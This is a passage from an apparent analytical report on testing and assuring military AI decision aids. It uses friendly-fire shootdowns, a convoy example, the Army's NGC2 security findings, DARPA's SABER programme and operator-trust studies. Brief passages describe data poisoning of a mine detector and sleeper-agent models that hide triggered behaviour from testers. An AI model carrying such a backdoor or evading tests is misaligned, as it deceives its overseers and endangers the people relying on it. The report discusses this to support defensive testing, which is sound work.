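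The crew operating the system had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust it, and their training had not focused on spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. The Tornado's crew had a procedure for flying home without IFF, but they didn't know they needed it. Ground staff had checked their transponder before the flight, but it had most likely lost power without triggering a cockpit warning.

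US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). The British board agreed that a working encrypted reply would have prevented the engagement. Transponders will fail on other aircraft too, so the board's longer list of contributing factors is more useful, because it explains why a single fault was enough to kill two people.

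The second shootdown led to a similar disagreement about blame. Ricks (2004) reports in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that a military investigation faulted operators at two Patriot batteries. Hawley warns against blaming the operators too much. Earlier tests had shown that the software misclassified aircraft, but developers did not fully fix the problem and the Army did not teach crews about it. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), operators had also trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of their skill in following everything else in the air.

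According to an internal Army report quoted by the television station CBS-11, a Patriot battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion, but nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. The Defense Science Board concluded that the links and software needed for a shared air picture did not exist, and that a battery could be "very much alone".

### What to display when data are late or missing

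The convoy commander can also lose her network connection if the enemy jams her radio or a hill blocks the signal. Kott expects such interruptions to be normal, so the commander's tablet must make sensible use of the data it already holds.

A "clear" report becomes less reliable with time because the enemy can lay a mine after the drone leaves. Suppose the tested risk of 0.58% holds for images up to six hours old, and after that the enemy is equally likely to set up an ambush at any hour. At a base rate of 5% a day, each further hour adds about 0.2 percentage points. The risk reaches the commander's 1% threshold after two more hours and about 3% after 12 more. The tablet still shows "clear", which was correct when it appeared but is now bad advice.

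The tablet should show when the drone took the images, because their arrival time can make old images look new. It should also list the sources that have stopped reporting. When the images pass the age limit, the tablet should replace "clear" with a third message, such as "no current assessment". A blank screen would be worse, since the driver still needs the map.

Old warnings should be handled differently from old "clear" reports. A mine found yesterday is probably still there unless somebody has removed it, so the tablet should keep showing the warning with its age. Deleting all data after six hours would make a dangerous road look unexamined, while keeping everything would leave old "clear" reports on display after conditions had changed.

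Headquarters staff also need to know about the interruption. Suppose they learn at noon that the enemy has blocked the detour, and they send an update. They see the update on their own map and assume the commander has seen it too. Her tablet should send a confirmation when it displays an important change, and the headquarters map should mark her convoy as "not informed" until the confirmation arrives. When her link returns, the tablet should highlight what changed during the interruption, because she may have made plans using the old map.

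### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The strike group was under attack from the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, and the cruiser's crew had mistaken the jets for Houthi anti-ship missiles. One missile destroyed a jet after its two crew members ejected, and the other passed one or two plane lengths behind its target. Nobody was seriously injured.

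The crew had been working with an unreliable network. Link 16, a data link that ships and aircraft use to share positions and other information, had performed poorly for weeks and was down for about three hours that evening, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigation's list of recurring IFF faults. They included old IFF data on the display and a failure to match IFF data with tracks from the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), which combines radar data from several ships.

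Part of the problem was in the software. A Navy officer told reporters that the fault in how IFF worked with other systems affected ships across the fleet. Another said the Navy had since spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis, the combat system that the Gettysburg and many other warships use.

Neither kind of fault forced anyone to fire, but sailors had not properly reported the failures up the chain of command, according to The War Zone, and the crew on duty didn't know that IFF wasn't working. Crew members also believed that all the friendly aircraft had landed, and the two jets appeared as "unknown". When a contact sends neither an IFF reply nor a position over Link 16, somebody who thinks both systems are working has two reasons to suspect it. On the Gettysburg, faults in the ship's own equipment could explain both missing signals, so they should have counted as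 very weak evidence of a threat.

In Kuwait the aircraft's transponder was silent, while in the Red Sea much of the trouble was on the ship trying to identify the aircraft. An operator who sees only an icon marked "unknown" can't tell which problem has occurred. A display could help by showing when the ship's IFF equipment last received a correct reply from a known friendly aircraft. If that was three hours ago, the operator has good reason to suspect the equipment.

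The network also failed to stop the mistake once people recognised it. Somebody said "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, but the officer responsible did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. The ship had fired both missiles within about a minute. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) reports that investigators thought the admiral commanding the strike group should have prevented the second shot.

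U.S. Fleet Forces Command's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), blamed too little joint training, poor cohesion in the strike group and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that sailors did not challenge a doubtful decision firmly enough. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) says investigators also found that the crew relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. The investigators judged the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", given everything available to him.

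Investigators found that sailors across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shots, which supports that judgement. But the public summary omits the equipment faults, and better discipline only partly remedies them. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the strike group, so its crew had little chance to learn how the shared systems failed. The Navy redacted much of the report, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how much each fault contributed.

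### How trust spreads from one aid to another

When a crew learns that a component is faulty, it has to decide how much to trust everything connected to it. Keller and Rice (2010) distinguished component-specific trust, in which a person judges each aid by its own performance, from system-wide trust, in which the person treats several aids as one system and trusts them all about equally. System-wide trust can produce a pull-down effect, in which one unreliable aid lowers trust in reliable aids beside it.

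Suppose the convoy commander has a second route aid that is like her first except that it misses half of the ambushes. When it reports "clear", the risk of an ambush is still 2.8%, so she should ignore it and keep following the first. If she trusts them equally, she will follow both or ignore both, and either choice is a mistake.

*Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes an experiment in which researchers at the US Air Force and two contractors looked for the pull-down effect among thirteen experienced fighter pilots, some of them retired. Each pilot flew six scenarios in a realistic cockpit simulator, with four drones per scenario. The pilots had to watch the drones for errors, report unusual behaviour and choose one drone to strike a ground target. Four scenarios included an unreliable drone, and in the other two every drone worked perfectly.

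The unreliable drone did not significantly reduce the pilots' trust in the other drones, but it did increase the pilots' workload. The researchers also gave the drones different names and suggested that they had different capabilities, in case this helped pilots judge them separately, but the names and suggestions made no significant difference.

The result is encouraging because earlier studies of the effect were done in laboratories, without real operators doing realistic military tasks. But thirteen people are too few to rule out a modest pull-down effect, and Joseph Lyons, who led the study, said that other researchers needed to replicate it with different people and tasks. The task may also have made it unusually easy to judge each drone separately, because the pilots knew to look for errors and could see which drone was making them. The convoy commander sees one word on a tablet and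 may not know whether a bad "clear" came from the drone, the detector or a late patrol report. If she can't trace the error to its source, she has little choice but to distrust the whole system.

Component-specific trust can also be a mistake when aids share parts. If two aids use the same drone camera and one misses a mine because the lens is dirty, the commander should trust the other less as well, so she needs to know which parts they share. After a warning that an enemy has entered the network, she must also decide which aids to trust less, but with less evidence. People's reactions to such warnings need separate study.

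### What only a test of the whole network can check

The convoy aid's claim tree includes trials in which testers cut or slow each link, but these cover only what one tablet does. The requirements below depend on several programs, units and people, so testers have to connect them and watch what happens.

| Requirement | Possible trial |
|---|---|
| The network counts one sensor's finding once, however many units forward it | Send one drone report through three units and look for any display that treats it as three |
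| Doubt about a result survives each handover between programs | Give the detector borderline images and compare its scores with what the last screen in the chain shows |
| Users know when their picture is old or differs from other people's | Delay some links without telling anybody, then ask each user what they believe about the road |
| Everyone who relies on a faulty component hears about the fault | Break a sensor just before a shift change and time how long the news takes to reach the new shift |
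| A correction arrives in time to matter | Withdraw a "clear" report after the convoy leaves and count the trucks that stop before the staged mine |
| Reliance on each aid follows that aid's performance | Make one aid unreliable and measure how often commanders still follow the others |

In March 2025 the Navy ran a test of this kind, linking USS Chosin, a cruiser of the same class as the Gettysburg, with a destroyer in a CEC network. The exercises revealed performance problems in both Aegis and CEC, according to *Aegis Modernization Program* by DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing. The public account doesn't describe the problems in detail, and DOT&E doesn't connect them with the shootdown three months earlier.

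Armed forces don't always carry out such tests. DOT&E also reports that nobody tested US Cyber Command's joint architecture as a whole under operational conditions in the 2025 financial year, though developers kept delivering its parts on separate schedules. The command has since named a lead organisation to test the whole. Limited space on test ranges is another obstacle, and DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* calls for larger and better connected ranges.

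Testers can't try every combination of faults. A network with ten links, each of which can be working, slow or down, has 59,049 possible states. Testing every pair of links, with each one either slow or down, takes 180 trials but would miss accidents that need three faults at once. Past accidents and near misses can suggest which larger combinations to add.

This kind of testing cannot measure very rare errors. To show with 95% confidence that an air-defence network shoots at fewer than one friendly flight in 20,000, testers would need about 60,000 friendly flights without a failure, more than the coalition flew in the 2003 campaign. They can learn more from a single exercise that recreates the conditions over Kuwait. A friendly aircraft could fly home with its transponder off, past a battery that has lost its data link, while the testers watch whether the battery's crew tries to fire.

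## Security assurance: showing that the aid and its data have not been altered

The faults that misled the crews over Kuwait and the Red Sea were accidents, but an enemy inside the convoy commander's network could cause similar faults deliberately and choose when they occur. Engineers learn how the aid performs when nobody has tampered with it by staging ambushes and cutting links. They need other evidence that the aid on the commander's tablet is still the one they tested and that the data it reads are genuine.

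### How a small chance of compromise changes the advice

When nobody has interfered with the aid, a "clear" report leaves a 0.58% risk of an ambush. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the enemy controls the aid. When he does, he makes the tablet show "clear" every day and sets an ambush on half of those days. These numbers, like the rest of the example, are invented. Over 1,000 days, the average results would be:

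| State of the aid | Days | "Clear" reports | Ambushes after "clear" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not compromised | 950 | 817 | 4.75 |
| Compromised | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| Total | 1,000 | 867 | 29.75 |

The risk after a "clear" report is now 29.75 in 867, or 3.4%, more than three times the commander's threshold. Following the aid would cause about 3,100 units of harm, compared with 1,000 for always taking the detour, so she would do better without the aid.

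A better detector would hardly help, because most of the ambushes happen on the 50 days when the enemy controls what the aid displays. Even if the uncompromised aid never missed an ambush, the risk of one after a "clear" report would still be 2.9%.

With her usual aid, the advice stays usable only if the chance of compromise is below about 0.7%. That limit depends on how the enemy uses his access. It falls to about 0.4% if he ambushes every convoy he has told to proceed, and rises to 3.8% if he ambushes one in ten. But staff may take longer to discover him if he ambushes only one in ten, because a few lost convoys look like the aid's ordinary misses.

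### Where an adversary can reach the aid

The aid's detector learned to recognise mines from labelled images. Somebody who can alter the images or labels can teach it a mistake, such as treating one kind of disturbed earth as harmless. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, warn that errors caused by this kind of attack, called data poisoning, are hard to detect afterwards. The best evidence that the data has not been poisoned is a provenance record for every batch of images, naming who collected it, labelled it and has changed it since. If one batch has a doubtful source, engineers can train a second detector without it and compare the two on the same roads. Even a complete record doesn't rule out deception, since the enemy may have staged the scene in an image.

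Training produces a model file, which the developer copies to every tablet. The developer can sign this file digitally, using a secret key to produce a code that no longer matches if anybody changes the file. A tablet that checks the signature will refuse an altered copy. The signature does not reveal whether somebody tampered with the model before the developer signed it.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe one form of such tampering, the sleeper agent, a model that behaves normally in tests but acts against its users when a particular trigger appears. They cite research suggesting that this behaviour can survive standard safety measures, including testers' attempts to provoke it. Researchers have seen it in experiments, not in a military aid. If it can happen there too, 299 clean trials would be weak evidence against a trigger that no tester thought to present. Engineers would have to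 rely more on records of who had access to the model during its development.

The tablet also runs maps, databases and an operating system from other companies. The army should have a list of these components, a security assessment of each one, and a signature on every update. Automatic scanners can search the code for known kinds of weakness. The scanners can miss new kinds, and an enemy may not be able to use every weakness the scanners find.

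An enemy can mislead the sensors without touching any software, by hiding a mine, building a false scene or transmitting a false signal. A signature on the drone's images shows that they came from the drone, but not that the road is as it looks. Evidence that the aid can withstand such deception has to come from adversarial testing, in which a team plays the enemy and tries to deceive the aid.

An enemy may find it easier to get in through a user account, by stealing a password or recruiting somebody who already has one. Access control limits the damage by letting each person open only what their job requires. Testers can check it by taking an ordinary account and trying to open everything else. Logs of who read or changed each item help staff find an intruder and work out which reports the intruder could have altered, provided that the intruder can't edit the logs and somebody reads them.

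On the radio links, an enemy can change a message, delay it, or send an old one again. If the signature covers the time of observation as well as the finding, the tablet can reject an altered message or a copy of yesterday's "clear". Testers can try each attack and count how often the tablet accepts the message. Signatures don't prevent jamming, so the claim tree also includes trials with cut links.

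Finally, malicious software on the tablet could change "threat" to "clear" after the aid has finished its work, and every earlier check would still pass. Useful evidence includes seals that show whether anyone has opened the case, and confirmation that the tablet starts only signed software. Staff can also send a known result through the whole system and check which word appears on the tablet's screen.

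### Permission to operate on a network

Before software runs on a US military network, an official has to authorise it. Reviewers typically check accounts, updates, logs and known weaknesses. If they are satisfied, the commander has some reason to believe that an outsider can't easily get into the system, but doesn't know whether its model resists deceptive inputs.

Suppose the enemy finds a way to cover mines that the detector never notices. This requires no stolen password or altered file, so every signature is valid, every log looks normal, and the authorisation remains in force. But the detector now misses every ambush and warns only about safe roads. A road it reports as "clear" therefore has a 5.5% risk of ambush, slightly higher than the 5% risk before consulting the aid.

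Ordinary penetration tests can miss this kind of attack, so the framework that Kapusta and colleagues propose allows for extra documents where existing reviews fall short. One example is an assessment of adversarial machine learning, in which attackers use inputs designed to make a model fail. The Pentagon has well-established procedures for testing cybersecurity under realistic conditions but no equivalent for AI, according to DARPA's call for research proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025).

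The convoy aid still lacks evidence from tests in which a team that knows how the detector works tries to hide mines from it on real roads. Testers should report the results of these tests separately from those of the ordinary trials. Even if the detector found every mine, the results would support a low miss rate only against that team's methods, and an enemy using a different method could hide mines much more successfully.

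Even a detector that nobody can fool is no use if an intruder with a stolen account can change its output.

### Security as a condition of safety

Engineers have traditionally treated safety, which protects people and their surroundings from a system, separately from security, which protects the system from outsiders. *Security-Informed Safety* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud, 2013) argues that this separation no longer makes sense, and adopts the slogan "if it's not secure, it's not safe". The paper says that safety systems now use ordinary components and networks, and that their supposed isolation is often a myth. Engineers had assumed that attackers couldn't reach these systems because they used special hardware or had no outside connection.

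Bloomfield and colleagues took the outline of a safety case for a device such as a medical infusion pump and asked how an attacker would affect each claim. The possible harms stayed the same, but their likelihood could change because someone might be trying to cause them. The claim that the device works had to include assumptions about the attackers and their resources. The claim that it would keep working had to allow for attackers becoming more capable while the device's protections stay the same, which may mean replacing equipment sooner. The researchers also found that much more depended on the claim that the supplier delivers the same device that was evaluated.

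An attacker can interfere with the evidence too. A compromised testing tool might insert malicious code or fail to report what it finds. The convoy aid's claim tree has a separate row for unauthorised changes, but an attacker could also undermine the other rows, for example by altering the log of the staged ambushes or the stored copy of the aid that staff use to detect a drop in performance.

Safety cases often rely on several independent barriers, so that one failure isn't enough to cause an accident. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that the barriers may not be independent once security is considered. For example, the convoy commander might count on her tablet, the headquarters map and a warning message as three separate protections. If all three use the same accounts, an intruder with one administrator's password could disable them together.

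Security measures can also make a system less safe to use, for example by locking a driver out of the map under mortar fire. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* reports that an early version of the tablet software for NGC2, the US Army's new command network, made soldiers repeatedly enter long passwords while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. Commanders pushed the vendors to let soldiers log in once, with further checks running in the background.

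Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) has adopted the same principle. Its *Security-informed safety* calls a safety case "incomplete and unconvincing" if it ignores the effects of security.

Bloomfield and colleagues support their argument with a worked outline but give no evidence that such safety cases prevent accidents. No networked system is perfectly secure, and the convoy commander can reasonably use an aid with a 0.1% chance of compromise, so their slogan would go too far if it meant that every system with a security weakness is unsafe. But the 0.58% risk after a "clear" report assumes that the enemy hasn't altered anything, and engineers should tell her so when they give her the figure.

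### Can security evidence yield a number?

Safety engineers in Britain often have to show that a risk is as low as reasonably practicable. Bloomfield and colleagues expect this to be "problematical" for security risks, and the convoy's 0.7% limit illustrates why.

By the zero-failure arithmetic, engineers would need about 410 independent trials without a compromise to support that limit with 95% confidence. A trial is hard to define here. Days without a detected compromise don't count, because a compromise can stay hidden for months. Checking 410 tablets doesn't help much if they all run the same software, since one flaw could let an enemy into all of them. A test team might make 410 failed attempts to break in, but these are not a random sample of the enemy's attempts. The enemy will look for the one method that works and can keep trying after the test ends.

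Engineers can make more progress by considering separately how often an intruder gets in and how long he stays. Together these determine the share of days on which the aid is compromised. If an intruder gets in once a year, staff must find and remove him in less than three days to keep that share under 0.7%. Staff can practise this by looking for harmless changes that testers make to the aid at times only the testers know. The testers record how many changes the staff find and how quickly.

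Suppose the chance of compromise is 5% but monitoring software immediately catches nine in ten compromises. The chance of an undetected compromise falls to about 0.5%, and the risk after "clear" falls to 0.9%, just under the threshold. Catching 29 planted changes in a row would support that detection rate, but an intruder who has studied the monitoring software will choose a change it tends to miss.

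No similar exercise can measure how often real enemies will get in, so intelligence and security staff have to estimate it from past intrusions, the enemy's skill and the weaknesses they know about. They can give a range and the reasons for it. If their estimates run from 2% to 10%, the commander should not follow the aid, whichever figure is right, but she can follow it if they run from 0.01% to 0.1%. A range from 0.1% to 5% doesn't settle whether she should follow it, and a single figure such as 0.5% would only hide the disagreement.

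She can then look for information that doesn't pass through the network. Suppose a scout vehicle drives ahead and finds nine in ten ambushes, whether or not the enemy controls the aid, and raises no false alarms. If the tablet shows "clear" and the scouts find nothing, the remaining risk of an ambush is about 0.35%, even with a 5% chance that the aid is compromised. Scouting takes time and puts the scouts in danger, but she can use it without knowing exactly how secure her tablet is.

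### The Army's NGC2 network

The US Army has had to deal with several of these weaknesses in NGC2. *Army Modernization* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the system as having four layers. Radios and satellites carry the data, computers and cloud services store and process it, a common data layer makes it available to different programs, and applications present it to soldiers. In 2025 a team led by Anduril, which makes drones and military software, won a contract worth about $100 million to build a prototype. The team included Palantir and Microsoft.

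BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*, a Reuters report, describes an internal memo of 5 September 2025 in which Gabriele Chiulli, the official responsible for authorising the prototype, severely criticised its security. Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or duties, and the system kept no log of what they did. It also hosted other companies' applications that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 serious weaknesses in its code, and three others each had over 200 weaknesses that still needed assessment.

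Chiulli concluded that an adversary might gain "persistent undetectable access" and that the Army should treat the system as very high risk. He also complained about "a rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight", as Pomerleau reports in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*.

Anduril told Reuters that the memo was an "outdated snapshot" and that it had already dealt with the concerns as part of normal development. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Leonel Garciga, then the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, said that the Army's process had quickly identified weaknesses and mitigated them (Collins, 2025, *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*).

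These replies may all be true. Armies test prototypes to find faults early, and a count of possible weaknesses can include many that an attacker couldn't use. But Palantir was answering for its own platform, while Chiulli had assessed the whole system. None of the reported replies included test results that would let an outsider judge the repairs. The missing logs were especially serious, because without them staff would struggle to tell whether anyone had already exploited the other weaknesses.

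The published findings are about accounts, logs and software from other companies. They don't include any test of whether NGC2's AI models resist deceptive inputs, so fixing everything on Chiulli's list would not show whether they do.

After the memo, Lieutenant General Jeth Rey, who oversees Army networks, told reporters that the Army was working on access rules based on each user's attributes. The Army also wanted to label data so that the right protection would follow the data across the network, as GovCIO Media's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2* reports. Such rules, if they work, would address the finding that any user could open everything.

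The Army then tested NGC2 in a series of exercises. Its test command reported that the radio and satellite layer worked well in early 2026, although the exercise did not push it to full capacity. According to GAO, the command deferred a review of the system's vulnerabilities until later events. In May the 4th Infantry Division used NGC2 during cyber and electromagnetic attacks that imitated real threats, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). The announcement gives no figures for how many succeeded.

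By July, when the division used NGC2 in a large mock battle in the Mojave Desert, the system contained more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. Officials told Axios that every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before soldiers use it. Security teams keep scanning new software while they integrate it and after it enters use. Army Cyber Command had also assessed the system's defences alongside the tests over the previous year and passed its findings to the developers.

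During recent testing, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked for a compromise. This is a clear improvement on a system with no logs, but Axios doesn't report what the investigators found. If testers had planted a fault, the tools caught it. If the application was only behaving oddly, the alarm was false and soldiers lost an application they might have needed. Either way, one alarm doesn't show how many attacks the tools missed.

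An enemy might also learn to trigger the quarantine. If he made the convoy aid look suspicious every morning, he could shut off its tablets without taking control of them, and the commander would have to take the detour every time. Testers should therefore measure false quarantines as well as missed intrusions.

The Army declared NGC2 "ready to scale" after the July exercise. Terrill reports in Military Times that the exercise lasted ten days and involved about 10,000 people. Major General Patrick Ellis, who commands the 4th Infantry Division, called the system "functional but not optimized". Some soldiers temporarily lost access to parts of it because of connection problems. While they learned to use their tablets, others kept backup maps on whiteboards, which are slow but can't be altered by an intruder over the network.

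Fielding has continued since then. III Armored Corps in Texas has begun to receive the radio and computing layers, but not the data and application layers (Lawrence, 2026, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*). I Corps, which covers the Pacific, is due to receive all four. Anduril announced in early October that it had won a contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years to expand NGC2, beginning with $162.8 million to extend the common data layer to I Corps. In June, the Army had chosen Anduril over Lockheed Martin to lead work on that layer (Lawrence, 2026, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*).

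A common data layer lets engineers fix a weakness for every unit with one repair, but a weakness they haven't found could expose all of those units at the same time. The Army tentatively plans to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of the 2032 financial year. At that scale, attack tests on one division's prototype won't be enough, and the Army will need to repeat them on the version that soldiers receive.

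### SABER and tests of AI under attack

The US military is also trying to develop the kind of test missing from NGC2's published security findings. DARPA's Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) programme aims to build a team that attacks military AI systems under realistic conditions. DARPA's *SABER* notes that researchers had shown by 2014 that they could manipulate an AI model by controlling its inputs, but concludes that the security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown".

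In most earlier experiments, the attackers had complete control of the input and full knowledge of the model. On a battlefield, an enemy may have neither, and changes in light, weather, distance and camera angle can make an attack that works in a laboratory fail. DARPA therefore treats the laboratory results as an upper limit on how effective such attacks will be. But in DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), the programme's manager, Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, is concerned that an adversary could combine several methods, a possibility researchers have not fully explored. Laboratory studies of one attack at a time could therefore overstate or understate the danger.

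SABER's plan has two nine-month exercises. In the first, testers try to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle, and in the second they try to make drones fail at their missions. The testers first use only existing methods to set a baseline, then repeat the experiment with newly developed tools after three, six and nine months. They receive no passwords or copies of the model in advance, so they have to find their own way in, as an enemy would. DARPA will judge each attack by its effect, its cost and the time it takes. This is more useful than a pass or fail result because an attack that takes a laboratory six months is a smaller threat to a convoy than one that takes a soldier ten minutes.

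The work is still at an early stage. SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) lists a $3.9 million award to BAE Systems on 1 February. In May, Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes field tests.

Some of the results should apply to the convoy aid, because its mine detector interprets sensor data, as does the AI that SABER covers. The programme excludes generative AI from its exercises, so it won't show whether an enemy can manipulate a language model that advises the commander to leave at dawn. The exercises also measure what happens to a vehicle or drone, so testers of a decision aid would still need to find out whether the person reading the screen notices the attack.

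### The 2026 defence authorisation act

In section 1533 of the defence authorisation act for the 2026 financial year, Congress requires a Pentagon team for AI model assessment and oversight to develop a standard framework for assessing AI. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, who describe this provision, want the Pentagon to fund more testing of aids used in decisions about force before the framework is complete. They also recommend that the Pentagon buy only aids that resist manipulation by an adversary.

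A common assessment framework could make it harder for a supplier to choose an easy test. It would be most useful to a convoy commander if it required separate results for intrusions and deceptive inputs, and if those results expired when the aid changed. With a single combined score, an aid with good passwords could score well even if its detector were easy to fool.

The final text of the same act would also hold back half of the Army's NGC2 money until the Army gives Congress more detail about buying, testing, integrating and fielding the system, according to Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Seek To Fence Off Half Of NGC2 Funding*. This gives Congress some leverage, but the Army can supply a test plan much more easily than a good test result. In August 2026 GAO found that the Army still had no detailed fielding schedule beyond fiscal year 2027 and no estimate of the system's lifetime cost. GAO's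 two recommendations were about schedule and cost, and neither would require the Army to show how often a team of attackers could get into NGC2 or how long it took anybody to notice.

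## How attacks and warnings change trust

Detecting an intrusion helps a convoy only if the people who rely on the aid then change what they do. A commander might hear that the enemy is in her network while her tablet still shows "clear" and looks normal. She may follow an aid that the enemy controls if she ignores the warning, or give up a sound one if she overreacts. Researchers have studied this choice for almost thirty years, mostly in small simulations.

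### Early Air Force research

The US Air Force paid for some of the earliest work. From April 1996, engineers at the State University of New York at Buffalo studied how an enemy could exploit a commander's dependence on a decision aid. Llinas, Drury and colleagues (1998), in *Studies and Analyses of Vulnerabilities in Aided Adversarial Decision Making*, imagined an aid that combines data from many sensors and estimates what the enemy is doing. They expected the commander to keep interpreting its output, so an attack on the data would succeed only if it changed the commander's decision, which depended partly on trust. Their report reviewed theories and models and recommended more research on how people come to trust automation.

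Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury, from the same group, published a trust questionnaire in 2000 that researchers now use for many kinds of automation. Its twelve statements reflect its origins, covering the system's deceptiveness and the user's suspicion of it as well as its reliability. But researchers can't tell from a low total score whether the user suspects an enemy or just dislikes the software.

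In *Assessment of operator trust in and utilization of automated decision aids* (2000), Bisantz and Seong examined whether it matters to users why an aid fails, for example through sabotage rather than an ordinary fault. Their experiment gave some support to their theory of what affects trust and use. But in *The Effect of External Safeguards on Human-Information System Trust*, Fields (2001) still listed as an open question whether trust falls further, and for longer, after an intentional malfunction than after an accidental one.

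### Suspicion and the attack monitor

In 2014 Philip Bobko and colleagues proposed a theory that separates suspicion from ordinary distrust. A suspicious person is uncertain about what is happening, thinks harder about possible explanations, and believes somebody may intend harm. The convoy commander may distrust a tablet that keeps crashing without being suspicious of it. If the tablet shows "clear" only on roads where trucks are later attacked, she has reason to be suspicious.

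*Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios* (Gay, Horowitz and colleagues, 2019) applied the theory to 32 Air Force officers, who each supervised an unmanned ground vehicle through eight simulated missions. An attack monitor called a sentinel alerted the officer to cyberattacks, but in some missions it missed an attack and in others it raised a false alarm.

Gay and colleagues rated 95.3% of the officers' responses to false alarms as highly desirable. The officers handled missed attacks much less well. They grew suspicious even without an alert and looked for more information, but they took longer to respond and their decisions varied widely. Gay and colleagues rated 17.2% of these responses as less desirable and counted 21.9% as over-reliance. The percentages are consistent with 64 responses to each kind of mission, two per officer. If so, and if the two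 categories don't overlap, 25 of the 64 responses to missed attacks were poor, compared with at most three of the 64 responses to false alarms.

More suspicious officers also performed worse on a combined measure of response quality and speed, but this doesn't show that suspicion impairs judgement. A missed attack is harder to handle than a quiet mission and also makes people suspicious, so the difficulty of the mission could explain both the suspicion and the worse performance. Checking a doubtful system also takes time, which lowers the speed part of the score even when the check is worth making.

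An alert alone did not make the officers more suspicious, but an alert together with an attack did. Gay, Horowitz and Kim, in *Operator Suspicion and Detection/Response to Cyber-Attacks on Unmanned Systems*, describe the alert as a prompt to search for more information, which can then create suspicion. Searching works well if an attack has visible effects, such as a vehicle turning the wrong way. But the convoy commander may find nothing, because a false "clear" looks exactly like a true one. She could then dismiss a correct alarm because she found nothing wrong, just as the officers rightly dismissed false ones.

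A later project at the University of Virginia studied how drone pilots respond once they know about an attack. In *Human-Machine Team (HMT) Concepts for Resilient Autonomous Systems* (2020), pilots chose between ways of recovering, some of which gave a better result but took more mission time. They could also take steps to confirm the attack first. The researchers expected pilots working with a monitor to choose better solutions than either pilots or software alone, but their summary reports no figures on this. The researchers also wanted the simulation to teach pilots to stay somewhat suspicious when no alert has come, the situation Gay's officers handled worst.

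### When most alarms are false

Most of a good monitor's alarms may be false, as may most of the aid's own warnings. Suppose the enemy controls the convoy aid on five days in 1,000, and the monitor raises an alarm on 90% of those days and on 5% of the others.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy controls the aid | 4.5 days | 0.5 days |
| Enemy does not control the aid | about 50 days | about 945 days |

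The commander should act on every alarm, even though about eleven in twelve are false. After an alarm, the chance of compromise is about 8%, which is above her limit of 0.7%.

Missing an attack does far more harm than responding to a false alarm. If she takes the detour because of a false alarm, she loses the aid's usual benefit, an average reduction of 0.36 units of harm a day. If she follows the aid on a day when the enemy controls it and ambushes half of the convoys, the expected harm is 50 units, compared with one for the detour. Over 1,000 days, the false alarms would add about 18 units of harm, and the correct ones would prevent about 220.

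By this arithmetic, the monitor would be worth having even if it raised a false alarm every other day, but commanders would probably stop obeying it. The officers in Gay's study handled false alarms well when they met perhaps two in one session. A commander who has taken the detour eleven times for nothing may well ignore the twelfth alarm, and an enemy who can trigger false alarms could keep doing so until she ignores them, then attack.

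### Warnings to busy people

Daly (2002), in *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment*, tested whether people who have lost trust in an aid use it less. His 40 participants, mostly Air Force graduate students and officer cadets, directed aircraft in a simulated air battle. Software recommended which aircraft to send against which threat. Participants could accept a recommendation with one click or direct each aircraft themselves, which took at least three.

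Before the battle, half the participants read that an enemy attack had temporarily shut the system down, and that it was working again but its recommendations were in doubt. The other half read a similar briefing without an attack. Daly also gave half of each group about two and a half times as many aircraft to manage as the other half.

| Briefing and workload | Trust afterwards, from 1 to 6 | Recommendations accepted |
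|---|---|---|
| No attack, light workload | 4.7 | 82% |
| No attack, heavy workload | 4.9 | 84% |
| Attack, light workload | 3.5 | 42% |
| Attack, heavy workload | 3.4 | 62% |

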